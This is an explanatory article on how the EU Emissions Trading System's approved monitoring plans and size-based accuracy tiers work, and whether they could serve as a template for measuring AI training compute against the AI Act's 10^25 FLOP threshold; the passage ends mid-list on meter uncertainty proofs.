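# Approved monitoring plans and accuracy tiers in EU emissions trading as a template for monitoring AI training compute

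## What emissions regulators and AI regulators need to measure

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) is the European Union's market in permits to emit greenhouse gases. A company that runs a power station or a cement works within the system must report its emissions every year, using a method that it has written down in advance and a public authority has approved. The more the plant emits, the more accurate the method has to be. AI regulation now also depends on a self-reported figure, the amount of computation used to train a model. In the EU this figure helps determine which developers take on the heaviest duties, yet there is no standard way of measuring it. The emissions procedure could serve as a template, but EU law does not connect the two subjects, so the case for borrowing it rests on analogy.

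### The carbon market

The EU ETS is a "cap and trade" system. The cap is the total quantity of greenhouse gas that all the companies in the system may emit, and it limits the number of allowances in circulation. The European Commission (2016) describes allowances as the system's currency. Each one gives its holder the right to emit one tonne of CO2, or the equivalent in another gas, and allowances have value because their number is limited. Companies receive some allowances free, buy others, and trade them. According to DEHSt, the German emissions trading authority, cutting emissions is worthwhile for a company if avoiding a tonne costs less than buying an allowance.

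The system covers about 40% of EU emissions, and an allowance cost €78.58 on 17 July 2026, according to Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026). The cap currently falls by 4.3% a year, but on 17 July the Commission proposed a slower decline after 2030. In November, Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) described a leaked compromise meant to shield industry from rising carbon costs. The dispute is over how many allowances to issue and who gets them free. None of the key changes listed in Mondaq's *EU ETS Review* affects how plants measure their emissions.

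The slogan "A tonne must be a tonne!" dates from the early days of the EU ETS. It means that each tonne emitted should be reported as one tonne and so require one allowance. *The Monitoring and Reporting Regulation* (2025), the European Commission's guide to the system's measurement rules, says this matters because money is at stake and because companies have to meet the cap jointly. If a plant emits 500,000 tonnes but reports 490,000, its owner saves about €786,000 at the July price. Unreported tonnes are also emissions on top of the cap, and competitors who measured properly have paid for allowances that the first plant did without.

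In most cases nobody measures the gas itself. For a plant that burns coal or natural gas, the usual method is a calculation, which the European Commission's *EU ETS Monitoring and Reporting* (2022) sets out as a product of four terms:

emissions = fuel quantity × net calorific value × emission factor × oxidation factor

The net calorific value is the energy in a tonne of fuel, the emission factor is the CO2 released per unit of that energy, and the oxidation factor corrects for fuel that does not burn completely. With made-up but realistic numbers, 100,000 tonnes of coal at 25 gigajoules a tonne and 0.095 tonnes of CO2 per gigajoule, burned completely, give 237,500 tonnes of CO2. If the meter weighing the coal reads 2% low, the total is 4,750 tonnes too low. The plant might use its own meter or the supplier's invoices, and it might use a default emission factor or send samples to a laboratory.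 Each of these choices can change the total, so the rules govern the method as well as the result.

### One year in the system

Four parties take part. The operator is the company responsible for the plant, which the rules call an "installation". The competent authority is the national body that supervises the operator. The verifier is an outside firm that the operator hires to check its annual report, and a national accreditation body supervises the verifiers. Under the European Commission's guidance, the timetable for 2026 emissions is as follows.

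| When | Who | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before monitoring starts | Operator | Drafts a monitoring plan and submits it |
| Before monitoring starts | Competent authority | Checks the plan against the EU rules and approves it |
| 1 January to 31 December 2026 | Operator | Monitors emissions in the way the plan lays down |
| By 31 March 2027 | Verifier | Checks the annual emissions report and issues an opinion |
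| By 31 March 2027 | Operator | Submits the verified report to the authority |
| From March 2027 | Competent authority | Spot-checks reports and requires corrections |
| By 30 June 2027 | Operator | Reports on possible improvements to the method, where this applies |
| By 30 September 2027 | Operator | Surrenders one allowance for each tonne |

A monitoring plan describes in writing how one installation determines its emissions. It is part of the greenhouse gas permit that every installation must hold, and a new plant needs an approved plan before it starts operating. The operator's staff follow the plan, and the verifier checks the emissions report against it. Inspectors from the authority can visit the site to check, for instance, whether the meters are the type named in the plan.

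An operator gains little by not reporting its emissions. If it sends no report, or one that breaks the rules or fails verification, the authority makes its own conservative estimate, which errs on the high side. The authority can also correct a figure that a verifier has already approved, and EU law sets no deadline for doing so.

The timetable produces data quickly, but the first totals are provisional. In April 2026 the Commission announced that emissions had fallen 1.3% in 2025, based on what operators had reported by 31 March. MarineLink's *EU Emissions Trading System Sustains Downward Trend in Emissions* (2026) noted that some shipping and aviation reports were still to come. By November the Commission put the fall at around 2%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU greenhouse gas emissions fell in 2025, but nine countries lagged behind* (2026).

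### Training compute and the $10^{25}$ line

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. During training, a developer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. For a large model, the arithmetic occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. FLOP measures the amount of work, whereas chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second.

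*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) puts the main training stage of Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta, at about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. It reports that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold each year between 2018 and 2024. The study, written for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, does not state the Commission's position.

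AI regulators would like to know what a model can do, preferably before its release, but capability is hard to establish before the model exists. Training compute is easier to estimate in advance because developers have to budget for it. Outsiders such as cloud providers could in principle check the figure without seeing how the model works. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold mostly exempts small developers.

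Monitoring training compute is useful only if compute is related to capability. The evidence for this is scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between the compute used to train a model and its performance. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 231 language models in which larger training runs produced models that were better at predicting the next word in a text. Other things being equal, a developer who uses less compute to stay under a threshold will therefore get a weaker model.

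The EU's AI Act applies this reasoning in Article 51(2) to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. If the cumulative compute used to train such a model exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The presumption brings extra duties, starting with notifying the Commission. Under Recital 111, cumulative compute includes not only the main training run but also other activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment. A model below the threshold can still be placed in the systemic-risk class on the basis of an official assessment. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but kept the timetable for the provisions on general-purpose models, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus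 on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports.

However, Erben and colleagues warn that pre-training compute has become a worse proxy for capability as the correlation between them has weakened. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, and most gains in capability used to come from it. They roughly estimate that supervised fine-tuning, a later stage of training, took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Llama 3. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built for step-by-step reasoning, used about 20% of its compute after pre-training, and its reasoning improved disproportionately. They also cite an experiment in which extra training raised a small model's score on a standard test of mathematical reasoning from 45% to 68%. The model had 1.3 billion parameters, and the extra training added about 2% to its compute.

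A clear rule on which activities belong in the total can fix part of this by preventing omissions. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Generating one move of self-play took about $5.4 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP, some 540 times the roughly $10^{11}$ FLOP used to train on that move. A count that left out the self-play would miss nearly all the compute.

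A monitoring procedure borrowed from the EU ETS could produce a more reliable FLOP figure, but it could not make that figure better evidence of what a model can do. Some models, OpenAI's o1 among the first, gain ability after training by computing for longer when they answer a question. Training methods also become more efficient, so the same number of FLOP produces more capability each year, and a model below a fixed threshold can come to match older models above it. Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best proxy available before deployment. They would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny rather than to track a fixed level of capability, and a rough proxy is plausibly good enough for that purpose.

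### The company produces the number

In both fields, the regulated company produces the number that determines its own duties. Probably nobody else could, because the operator has the fuel meters and the developer has the records of the training run.

The company also chooses the method. An EU ETS operator picks from a set of permitted approaches, such as calculating emissions from fuel or measuring the gas in the chimney, and may combine them, but the authority must approve its choice. For training compute, Erben and colleagues find no standard methodology across different kinds of model and training. One common approach uses the chips and how long they ran, and the other uses the size of the model and its training data. Across 23 comparisons, the two approaches differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If a developer's lower estimate is $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and the higher one differs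 by that factor, the higher estimate is about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$, so an honest developer could report a figure on either side of the EU's threshold depending on the method it chose.

Two features of the EU ETS are directly relevant to this problem. One is that the authority approves the operator's method in advance. The operator commits to the method before the year's figure exists, so it cannot run several calculations in March and report the most convenient result, and it needs the authority's consent to change the method significantly later.

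The rules also require more precision from larger emitters. They define levels of data quality, known as tiers, for each input to the calculation. For the quantity of fuel burned, tier 4 means an uncertainty of no more than ±1.5%. Large installations must in principle reach the highest tier for all but their smallest fuel and material flows, while those emitting less than 25,000 tonnes a year may generally use the lowest. This is presumably because a 1% error is 10,000 tonnes at a plant that emits a million tonnes, but 200 tonnes at one that emits 20,000.

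### A price per tonne and a line to cross

That reasoning depends on operators paying for each tonne they emit, a feature of the carbon market that most compute rules lack. The EU ETS has thresholds (a combustion plant, for example, is generally covered above 20 megawatts), but a covered plant needs another allowance for each further tonne. An error of a given number of tonnes therefore has the same price wherever it occurs, and someone else in the system bears the consequences.

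The AI Act does not charge developers per FLOP. Its presumption depends only on whether the total exceeds $10^{25}$, and one developer's undercount does not disadvantage another. Erben and colleagues observe that compute thresholds operate on order-of-magnitude scales, and they give the example of a run of $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP that a developer overestimates as $4 \times 10^{25}$. (They call this a 200% overestimate, though it is a doubling.) That error would be enormous for a fuel meter, but it does not change the model's legal status because both figures exceed the threshold. For a model that its developer puts at $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a 12% underestimate would change that status.

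## Writing an emissions monitoring plan and getting it approved

An operator in the EU ETS needs an approved monitoring plan before it starts monitoring. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018), known as the Monitoring and Reporting Regulation (MRR), sets out what a plan must contain but not how to write one. The Commission's guidance, which is not legally binding, offers a 13-step sequence for writing the plan.

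### From the plant's boundary to its meters

The operator first draws the boundary of the installation, which determines which emissions count. Emissions during start-ups, shutdowns and emergencies are included, but those from forklift trucks and other mobile machinery generally are not. If a plant's forklifts and boilers share a diesel tank, the operator therefore has to subtract the diesel used by the forklifts.

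The second step is to estimate the plant's annual emissions, which determine whether it is in category A, B or C, with the largest emitters in C. An existing plant can use verified figures from previous years, while a new one needs a conservative estimate.

The operator then lists its source streams, the fuels and materials whose use or production causes emissions, and sorts them by size. The European Commission illustrates this with a fictitious plant that makes steel products. Natural gas, at 100,000 tonnes of CO2 a year, is a major source stream, and recycled material, at 50,000 tonnes, is a minor one. Pig iron, alloying elements and scrap are "de-minimis", so a cautious estimate is usually enough. The steel itself is listed at minus 1,000 tonnes because carbon that leaves the plant in its products is not emitted there. A coal-fired boiler is the largest emitter, at 400,000 tonnes, but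 it is not a source stream because instruments in the chimney measure its emissions directly.

With this list in hand, the operator looks up the tier it must meet for each input to the calculation. Much of the practical work comes in the fifth step, when the operator goes through its possible sources of data. Some fuels, such as natural gas, usually pass through a meter on their way into the plant. Others arrive in separate deliveries, and the operator has to work out from its purchases how much it burned:

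$Q = P - E + (S_{begin} - S_{end})$

$Q$ is the quantity used, $P$ the quantity bought, and $E$ the quantity passed on to users outside the system. The two $S$ terms are the stocks at the beginning and end of the year. For example, if a plant buys 100,000 tonnes of coal, passes on 2,000 and runs its stockpile down from 8,000 tonnes to 5,000, it has burned 101,000 tonnes.

Somebody therefore has to measure the stockpile, in theory at midnight on 31 December. The MRR allows the operator to choose the next most suitable day, or to estimate the amount where direct measurement is impossible or too expensive. This can happen with heavy fuel oil, when a solid layer on top of the liquid makes it hard to tell how full the tank is.

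An operator that has its own meter can use the fuel supplier's instead only if it shows the authority that the supplier's meter meets at least the same tier, gives more reliable results and is less exposed to data-handling errors. It therefore cannot choose the supplier's meter just because it gives a lower reading.

An operator that uses laboratory analysis to determine the other terms in the calculation, such as the emission factor, has to use an accredited laboratory or show that its laboratory is equally competent. It also needs a sampling plan that specifies who takes samples, where, how often and in what quantity.

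If the operator finds at this point that it cannot meet a required tier, it can ask for a lower one on grounds of cost or technical feasibility. If that is not possible either, it can propose a fall-back methodology outside the tier system, as the fictitious steel plant does for its recycled material.

### Following the data through the company

The operator next traces every figure from the meter or invoice to the annual report, noting who takes the data from where, what they do with it and who receives the result. The European Commission recommends drawing a flow diagram of these steps. Mistakes are likely wherever people or several computer systems handle data. For example, someone may copy an accurate meter reading into the wrong column. The MRR therefore requires a control system, made up of a risk assessment and control activities.

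In the risk assessment, the operator considers how likely an omission, misrepresentation or error is at each point in the data flow, and how much it would change the annual total. Most operators rate the risk as low, medium or high. For instance, if one department sends paper copies to another, they may arrive late or someone may make a mistake when entering the data. To reduce these risks, the operator could send the data electronically, search the spreadsheet for gaps and duplicates, or have a second person check the entries. It then rates the risk again, and repeats the process until it considers the remaining risks low enough for a report free of material misstatements, meaning errors big enough to matter.

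The results can also change the earlier choice of data source. If several meters could supply the same figure, the operator should use the one with the lowest uncertainty and the lowest risk. A precise meter may not be the best choice if its readings pass through a long chain of spreadsheets. The operator may have to repeat these steps before it starts writing the plan. The Commission generally advises operators to keep the method as simple as possible, with robust meters and short data flows, and to imagine what a verifier would ask about the result.

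### What the authority receives

Annex I of the MRR sets the minimum contents of a plan. One of them is a list of all the points where greenhouse gases leave the plant, covering breakdowns and commissioning as well as normal operation. Another is a procedure for regularly checking whether the plan is still up to date. Drawing on the elements that the European Commission describes, a plan for a plant that calculates its emissions would typically contain:

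- a description of the installation, its source streams and their classification;
- the formulae for the calculation, and the tier that the operator actually applies to each input, even if this is higher than the minimum;
- the source of each figure, such as a meter, an invoice or a laboratory analysis, and the method of determining year-end stocks;
- arrangements for maintaining and calibrating the meters;
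- the data flows and control activities, including how the operator stores data and protects them against manipulation.

Most operators fill in a standard template. The Commission publishes one, and some member states have their own version or an online system.

Article 12 requires two supporting documents. The first is evidence, based on an uncertainty assessment, that the operator's method meets the tiers in the plan. Uncertainty is the range around a value, in per cent, that contains 95% of the values it could reasonably have. For a quantity of fuel, the assessment covers the uncertainty the manufacturer specifies for the meter, the uncertainty of its calibration, and anything about its use that could make it less accurate. It also covers year-end stocks if the plant calculates its fuel use from deliveries and can store at least 5% of its annual consumption.

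The Commission concedes that many operators lack the resources for a full assessment of this kind, so the MRR allows shortcuts. If the meter's surroundings suit its specifications, the operator may use the maximum error permitted for that instrument in service as the uncertainty. If the meter is subject to national legal metrological control, the state supervision of instruments used in trade, the operator can use the legal maximum error without further evidence, because another public authority already supervises the meter.

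The second supporting document is the result of the risk assessment, which must show that the control activities deal adequately with the risks. Installations with low emissions (under 25,000 tonnes a year) do not have to submit it. If they work from purchase records, they do not need an uncertainty assessment either.

### Written procedures and the waste-fuel example

A plan that described every monitoring task in full would need constant amendment. The MRR therefore has operators describe tasks that are less crucial, or that change often, in separate written procedures. The plan contains a summary of each procedure, and the authority sees the full text only if it asks. The operator may rewrite a procedure without notifying anyone, provided the new version still fits the summary.

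The European Commission explains the reason for this with the example of a plant that burns municipal or industrial waste. Its deliveries vary, and new types of waste turn up from time to time. If each type were a source stream of its own, the operator would have to amend the plan whenever a new one arrived, and the authority would have to approve each amendment. Yet the staff might weigh, sample and analyse the new waste exactly as they did the old. The solution is to treat all the waste as one source stream and write a procedure for deciding whether a delivery belongs to it:

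1. Staff at the gate report each delivery to the shift manager responsible for emissions monitoring.
2. The shift manager checks the waste against a quality standard. The plant accepts only waste catalogue numbers that the authority has permitted, and the waste must have a suitable calorific value, humidity and particle size. In case of doubt, the plant's laboratory analyses it.
3. Waste that does not meet the standard goes into storage until the plant has determined its calculation factors. It also goes on a list of new materials, which the operator sends to the authority in the first week of November each year.
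4. The plant can then burn the waste. The shift manager enters its mass and calculation factors in a data log.

The authority approves the general arrangement, and the operator applies it to individual deliveries. This reduces paperwork, but the authority can no longer object before the plant burns an unusual load, and it may not hear about the load until November. That seems reasonable as long as the monitoring method stays the same, which is the case the Commission has in mind.

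For each procedure, the plan must give a title and reference, the post responsible, a brief description, the location of the records and, where relevant, the computer system and technical standards. It names a post instead of a person so that it doesn't need updating when staff change. In one of the Commission's examples, the environmental officer keeps a calendar of when each meter needs calibration or maintenance. Every week the officer checks what is due in the next four weeks, books outside experts where necessary and reports any problems to the plant manager. An operator could presumably switch to checking the calendar every day without involving the authority, but dropping the checks would contradict the description in the plan.

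Most of the tasks that belong in procedures by default are of this kind, such as training staff and assuring the quality of measurements. Some affect the total more directly, such as filling gaps in data. If a meter fails for a month, a method that underestimates the missing emissions could save the operator money. The summary's level of detail therefore matters. Under the Commission's standard, the authority should be able to understand the procedure's content from the summary and reasonably assume that the operator maintains and follows a full version. The verifier can also ask for the full text.

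### The approval decision

Writing the plan may take a few working days for a simple plant or several months for a complex one. The authority then needs a few weeks or months to assess the plans it receives, and the operator needs some more weeks to put the approved plan into practice. In the European Commission's idealised timetable for the start of a new trading period (one of the multi-year phases of the EU ETS), operators revise their plans between May and September and submit them from July onwards. The authority finishes its approvals by December, and monitoring under the new plans starts on 1 January.

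The process differs between member states. Usually the authority checks whether the information is complete and whether the plan suits the plant and complies with the MRR. If the operator wants to use a simplified method or a lower tier than the rules otherwise require, it has to justify this, and the authority has to judge the justification.

An authority can reject a plan it finds deficient or require improvements, which can delay the opening of a new plant. If it later finds that a plan in use does not comply with the MRR, it can ask the operator to change the plan, and the operator must do so.

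Approval is largely a review of documents. An authority can tell from them that a certain type of meter would meet the required tier, but only later checks can show whether that meter is installed.

### Changing an approved plan

Article 14 requires the operator to check regularly whether its plan still fits the installation, and to modify the plan in six situations. The operator must act if new fuels or activities cause emissions that the plan does not cover, if the old method turns out to have produced incorrect data, or if a new instrument makes more accurate data available. It must also act if a change to the plan would improve accuracy at a reasonable cost, if the authority asks it to correct a plan that breaks the rules, or if it needs to respond to a verifier's suggestions.

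How much say the authority has depends on the kind of change, as the European Commission explains:

| Kind of change | What the operator must do |
| --- | --- |
| Significant change to the plan | Notify the authority without undue delay and obtain its approval |
| Non-significant change to the plan | Notify the authority, if it agrees in a single batch by 31 December; no approval needed |
| Change to a written procedure that still fits its summary | Nothing; the operator makes the change on its own responsibility |

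Article 15 gives a non-exhaustive list of significant changes. It includes new source streams, a switch between calculating emissions and measuring them in the chimney, a change to a default value that the plan specifies for a calculation factor, and new sampling or calibration methods that directly affect accuracy. Any change of tier is also on the list, so an operator needs approval even to adopt a stricter one. The authority makes the final decision on whether a change is significant, and an operator in doubt should assume that it is.

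A plant may change its operations before the authority has approved the amended plan. Suppose a plant starts burning a new fuel in June and the authority does not decide on the amended plan until September. The old plan does not cover the new fuel, and the authority may still refuse the new plan. Under the Commission's guidance, the operator should apply the new plan immediately if it can reasonably expect approval, for example because it will monitor the new fuel to the same tiers as similar fuels. If the operator is unsure, Article 16 requires it to monitor under both plans in parallel. Once the authority approves the new plan, the operator uses only the data collected under that plan, from the date the plan applies.

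Parallel monitoring takes extra work, but without it a refusal could leave the operator with three months of data from an unapproved method. Monitoring with both methods may give the operator two totals for the summer, and the authority's decision determines which one counts.

The guidance is looser than the law on one point. Article 16 of the European Commission's regulation, in the copy the UK retained when it left the EU, permits early use of the new plan but does not require it. Its conditions also differ from those in the guidance. The operator must reasonably assume that the change is not significant, or the old plan must lead to incomplete data. The article also requires a record of every modification, with a description, a justification and the relevant dates, so that a verifier can establish which method applied when.

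Plans may also need updating when the MRR changes, but the 2024 amendments seem to have been the last substantive ones. FAOLEX, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's legal database, lists the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/842* (2025) as the latest amendment. It only corrects errors in the French and Swedish versions, including one about how often operators must analyse flue gas. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 17 July, is meant to bring "targeted simplifications" to the EU ETS, but it would amend the directive underlying the system, not the MRR.

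### Improvement reports

The operator has to keep looking for ways to improve its method, even if nothing at the plant changes. It submits two kinds of report on this to the authority and may combine them.

If the verifier recommends improvements, the operator must respond in a report by 30 June of the same year, unless it has already submitted an amended plan that covers them all. Installations with low emissions must consider the recommendations but need not write the report.

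The operator must submit the other report even if the verifier has found nothing. According to European Commission guidance, it is due every two years for category C installations, every three years for category B and every five years for category A. (A footnote in the same guidance gives one, two and four years, which seem to be left over from an earlier edition.) The deadline is again 30 June, and the authority may extend the deadline for either report to 30 September.

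This second report is mainly about plants that do not yet meet the tiers they would have to meet if cost and feasibility were no obstacle. For each possible improvement, the operator must either describe it with a timetable or provide evidence that it is technically impossible or unreasonably expensive. An operator that uses a fall-back methodology must explain why it still cannot reach the lowest tier. Once the authority approves the report, the operator must carry out the improvements on the agreed timetable and amend its plan where necessary.

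An exemption granted when the plan was first approved is therefore open to review. A meter that cost too much three years ago may be affordable now, or the plant may have grown enough for the extra accuracy to be worth the money. If the operator can show that its reasons will hold for longer, the authority may lengthen the interval to three years for category C and four for category B. The interval for category A stays at five years.

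## Setting accuracy requirements by the size of the emitter

The tier an operator must meet depends on how much the plant emits and how much of that comes from the fuel or material in question. In the preamble to the MRR, the European Commission says that plants with "lower, less consequential annual emissions" should not have to put disproportionate effort into monitoring, as long as their figures remain acceptably accurate.

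### Sorting plants and fuels

Article 19 sorts installations by their average annual emissions. Category A covers those emitting up to 50,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, category B those emitting more than 50,000 and up to 500,000, and category C those emitting more than 500,000. A category A plant that averages less than 25,000 tonnes can also count as an "installation with low emissions", which brings further simplifications.

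The average comes from verified emissions in the previous trading period. For the period that began in 2021, an existing plant uses its figures for 2013 to 2020. The average excludes CO2 from biomass that meets the EU's sustainability criteria, because the EU ETS counts that as zero. It includes CO2 that the plant captures and sends elsewhere, such as to underground storage. The European Commission says that including this CO2 gives a better indication of how much greenhouse gas arises at the plant.

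The operator then sorts its source streams. It adds up the CO2 from all of them, plus any emissions it measures directly in a chimney. Carbon that leaves in products enters this sum as a positive number, even though it reduces the plant's emissions, because the aim is to see how much carbon the operator has to keep track of. The operator may then pick small streams for lighter treatment, within these limits:

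| Class | Joint limit for all streams in the class | Absolute cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| De-minimis | Less than 1,000 tonnes a year or less than 2% of the sum, whichever is greater | 20,000 tonnes |
| Minor | Less than 5,000 tonnes a year or less than 10% of the sum, whichever is greater | 100,000 tonnes |
| Major | Everything else | None |

The fixed amounts help small plants. At a plant with a sum of 30,000 tonnes, 10% is only 3,000 tonnes, but the operator may still treat almost 5,000 tonnes as minor. The caps affect plants with a sum above a million tonnes. At 3 million tonnes, the minor streams together can make up only about 3% of the sum.

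Because the limit applies to the streams jointly, an operator cannot get the lighter treatment for all of a major fuel by dividing it into a dozen small streams, perhaps one for each supplier.

The Commission's guidance illustrates the sorting with a fictitious steel plant. Its sum is 559,000 tonnes, so the limit is 55,900 tonnes for minor streams and 11,180 for de-minimis ones. Natural gas, at 100,000 tonnes, is too large to be minor, but the recycled material, at 50,000, is small enough. The pig iron, alloying elements, scrap and steel products total 9,000 tonnes, so they can all be de-minimis. Subtracting the carbon in the steel gives emissions of 557,000 tonnes, which puts the plant in category C.

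### What an uncertainty of 1.5% means

The requirements for fuel quantities limit uncertainty, which is the range in which the true value probably lies. Uncertainty covers both inaccuracy and imprecision. As the European Commission uses the terms, measurements are accurate if their average is close to the true value, and precise if repeated measurements of the same thing agree. A weighbridge that always reads 2% low is precise but inaccurate, while one whose readings scatter widely around the right weight is accurate but imprecise.

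Article 3 of the European Commission's regulation defines the uncertainty range as the one containing 95% of the values that one could reasonably attribute to a quantity, taking into account both systematic and random effects. The range must also reflect any uneven spread in the values.

The European Commission gives the example of a category C plant that burns 280,000 tonnes of coal a year and has to keep the uncertainty within ±1.5%. Its measuring system must be accurate enough that the true quantity has a 95% probability of being within 4,200 tonnes of the reported one. With the made-up coal values from the first section (2.375 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of coal), burning 4,200 tonnes emits almost 10,000 tonnes of CO2, worth about €784,000 in allowances at the July 2026 price.

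The MRR's 95% confidence level is easy to misapply because laboratories often work with the "standard uncertainty". This is one standard deviation, which covers the true value only 68% of the time if the errors follow a normal distribution. To reach 95%, the operator has to multiply it by 1.96, often rounded to 2. A meter with a standard uncertainty of 1% therefore has an uncertainty of about 2% under the MRR, which exceeds a limit of 1.5%.

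The limits also apply to the annual total, not to each reading. Suppose a plant receives 400 equal truckloads of coal and weighs each with an independent random error of ±5%. The errors largely cancel, and the uncertainty of the annual total is 5% divided by the square root of 400, or 0.25%. But if the weighbridge reads 2% low every time, the annual total is 2% too low no matter how many trucks arrive. A persistent bias can therefore matter much more than random error, which is one reason the rules put so much emphasis on calibration, the comparison of an instrument with a known standard.

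An operator reports a single number and surrenders allowances for exactly that number, since it cannot surrender "N ± x%" allowances. The European Commission gives this as the reason plans need approval and operators have to show that they meet their tiers. The authority cannot tell from the number in the registry how uncertain it is, or whether it came from a good meter or a bad one.

### The tiers

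For the quantity of fuel, each tier is a maximum uncertainty. For the other terms in the calculation, such as the emission factor, each tier is a method. The European Commission sets out both, and for a fuel they look like this in simplified form:

| Tier | Quantity of fuel over the year | Emission factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ±7.5% | International standard value, or an earlier analysis that is still valid |
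| 2 | ±5.0% | National or similar value, or an established correlation |
| 3 | ±2.5% | Laboratory analysis, or an equally reliable correlation |
| 4 | ±1.5% | (no such tier) |

The steps for net calorific value are almost the same, except that at tier 2 the operator may also take the value from the fuel supplier's purchasing records. To use a correlation, the operator measures something simple, such as the density of an oil, and infers the emission factor from it. At tier 2, the operator must confirm the correlation in the laboratory at least once a year.

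A national average for coal may be inaccurate for a particular shipment, even if it describes the country's coal well overall. Laboratory analysis is the most demanding option because each result applies only to the batch sampled, so the operator has to keep sampling. The authority can agree to fewer samples if the fuel hardly varies. The operator has to show that past results varied by no more than a third of the uncertainty allowed for the fuel quantity. At tier 4, this limits the variation to 0.5%.

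The oxidation factor is an exception. Any plant may use tier 1, which assumes that all the carbon in the fuel turns into CO2. This can only overstate emissions, so the authority has little reason to require a higher tier. The rules are also looser for "commercial standard fuels" such as petrol, propane and jet fuel. Their calorific value varies by no more than 1%, so even the largest plants may use the category A tiers for these fuels' calculation factors.

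No tier limits the overall uncertainty of the emissions calculated for a fuel. A plant could measure its coal to within 1.5% and still misstate its emissions by several per cent because its emission factor did not match that coal. The rules address this indirectly by generally requiring plants that must have the most accurate meters to use laboratory analysis as well.

The requirements for plants that calculate their emissions are, in outline:

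| Installation | Major streams | Minor streams | De-minimis streams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Category C | Highest tier | Highest tier, with more room for exceptions | Cautious estimate |
| Category B | Highest tier | Highest tier, with more room for exceptions | Cautious estimate |
| Category A | Minimum tiers in Annex V of the MRR | Minimum tiers in Annex V, with more room for exceptions | Cautious estimate |
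| Low emissions | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Cautious estimate |

In the bottom row and the right-hand column, the operator must meet a higher tier if it can do so "without additional effort", meaning without notable cost. For example, a plant with low emissions that already has a meter accurate enough for a higher tier cannot claim tier 1 for it.

Categories B and C start from the same requirements and differ mainly in how far the authority may lower a tier because of cost or feasibility. The bigger step is therefore at 50,000 tonnes, where a plant moves from the Annex V minimums to the highest tiers. The step at 500,000 tonnes affects only plants that need an exception.

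The steel plant's natural gas is a major stream in category C, so the operator has to determine the quantity to within ±1.5% and, in principle, have the gas analysed for its calorific value and emission factor. The coal boiler's emissions are measured in the chimney, and these measurements have to meet the highest tier in a parallel set. Monitoring of the recycled material should also meet the highest tier, but the material varies so much that the operator uses a fall-back methodology.

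If the natural gas meter just meets tier 4, it leaves an uncertainty of 1,500 tonnes of CO2. If the operator's estimates for the four de-minimis streams were out by half, the error would be 4,500 tonnes, three times as much but still only 0.8% of the plant's emissions. As a safeguard, these estimates must be "conservative", meaning that they must not understate emissions. The operator therefore pays for any overestimate and has a reason to measure better if that becomes expensive.

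### The same percentage at a small and a large plant

Suppose that one plant emits 20,000 tonnes a year and another a million, each from a single fuel, and that the quantity of fuel is the only source of uncertainty:

| Annual emissions | Uncertainty at ±7.5% | Uncertainty at ±1.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 tonnes | 1,500 tonnes | 300 tonnes |
| 1,000,000 tonnes | 75,000 tonnes | 15,000 tonnes |

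Moving from the lowest tier to the highest narrows the range by 1,200 tonnes on either side at the small plant and 60,000 at the large one. At the July price, allowances for those amounts cost about €94,000 and €4.7 million. A meter for the large plant may cost more, but probably not fifty times more, so each euro spent on accuracy there narrows the range by many more tonnes.

Even at tier 4, the large plant's uncertainty range in tonnes is ten times as wide as the small plant's at tier 1. To match the small plant's 1,500 tonnes, the large plant would need an uncertainty of 0.15%, far below what the European Commission lists for common industrial meters.

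Errors at small plants can also partly cancel out when their emissions are added together. Fifty plants that each emit 20,000 tonnes emit a million tonnes in total. If their errors are independent, the uncertainty of that total is 1,500 tonnes multiplied by the square root of 50, or about 10,600 tonnes. This is less than the 15,000 tonnes at the single large plant, although each small plant's percentage uncertainty is five times as large. The errors do not cancel if they are all in the same direction, for example because the plants share an unsuitable default value or because operators tend to choose whatever gives a low result. In the worst case, the total for the fifty plants would be wrong by 75,000 tonnes. Loose tiers for small emitters are therefore easier to defend if someone also checks for bias, and the MRR forbids operators to be "systematically" or "knowingly" inaccurate whatever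 their size.

This reasoning depends on adding tonnes across plants under a common cap, so it would not apply directly to tiers for training compute, where the law applies to each model separately.

### Proving that a meter is good enough

A thorough uncertainty assessment could cover the meter's age, the temperature, corrosion, the length of straight pipe in front of the meter and many other factors. The European Commission remarks that, for an ambitious researcher, such an assessment "never ends". An operator may always carry out a full assessment, and the guidance does not rank any of the shortcuts above it.

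The simplest proof is available to an operator whose meter is under legal metrological control. The operator can submit the certificate of official verification and use the "maximum permissible error in service" from national law as the uncertainty.

The tiers limit an instrument's error in service, meaning in daily use, where conditions are less favourable than in an inspector's test. Metrology authorities usually allow twice as much error in service as in the test. This factor of two comes from long experience with approved instruments, not from statistics, and it differs for some types (it is 1.25 for automatic weighing systems, for instance). A gas meter that is allowed a 1% error in the test is therefore treated as having a 2% error in service, which meets tier 3 but not tier 4. The meter may well be more accurate than the law requires, but the operator then has to prove that in another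 way.

One alternative is to use the maximum error in service that the manufacturer specifies. For this the operator has to:

- find out the conditions for which the meter is designed, such as the range of flow, temperature and pressure;
- show, preferably with a checklist, that the conditions at the plant are within that range;
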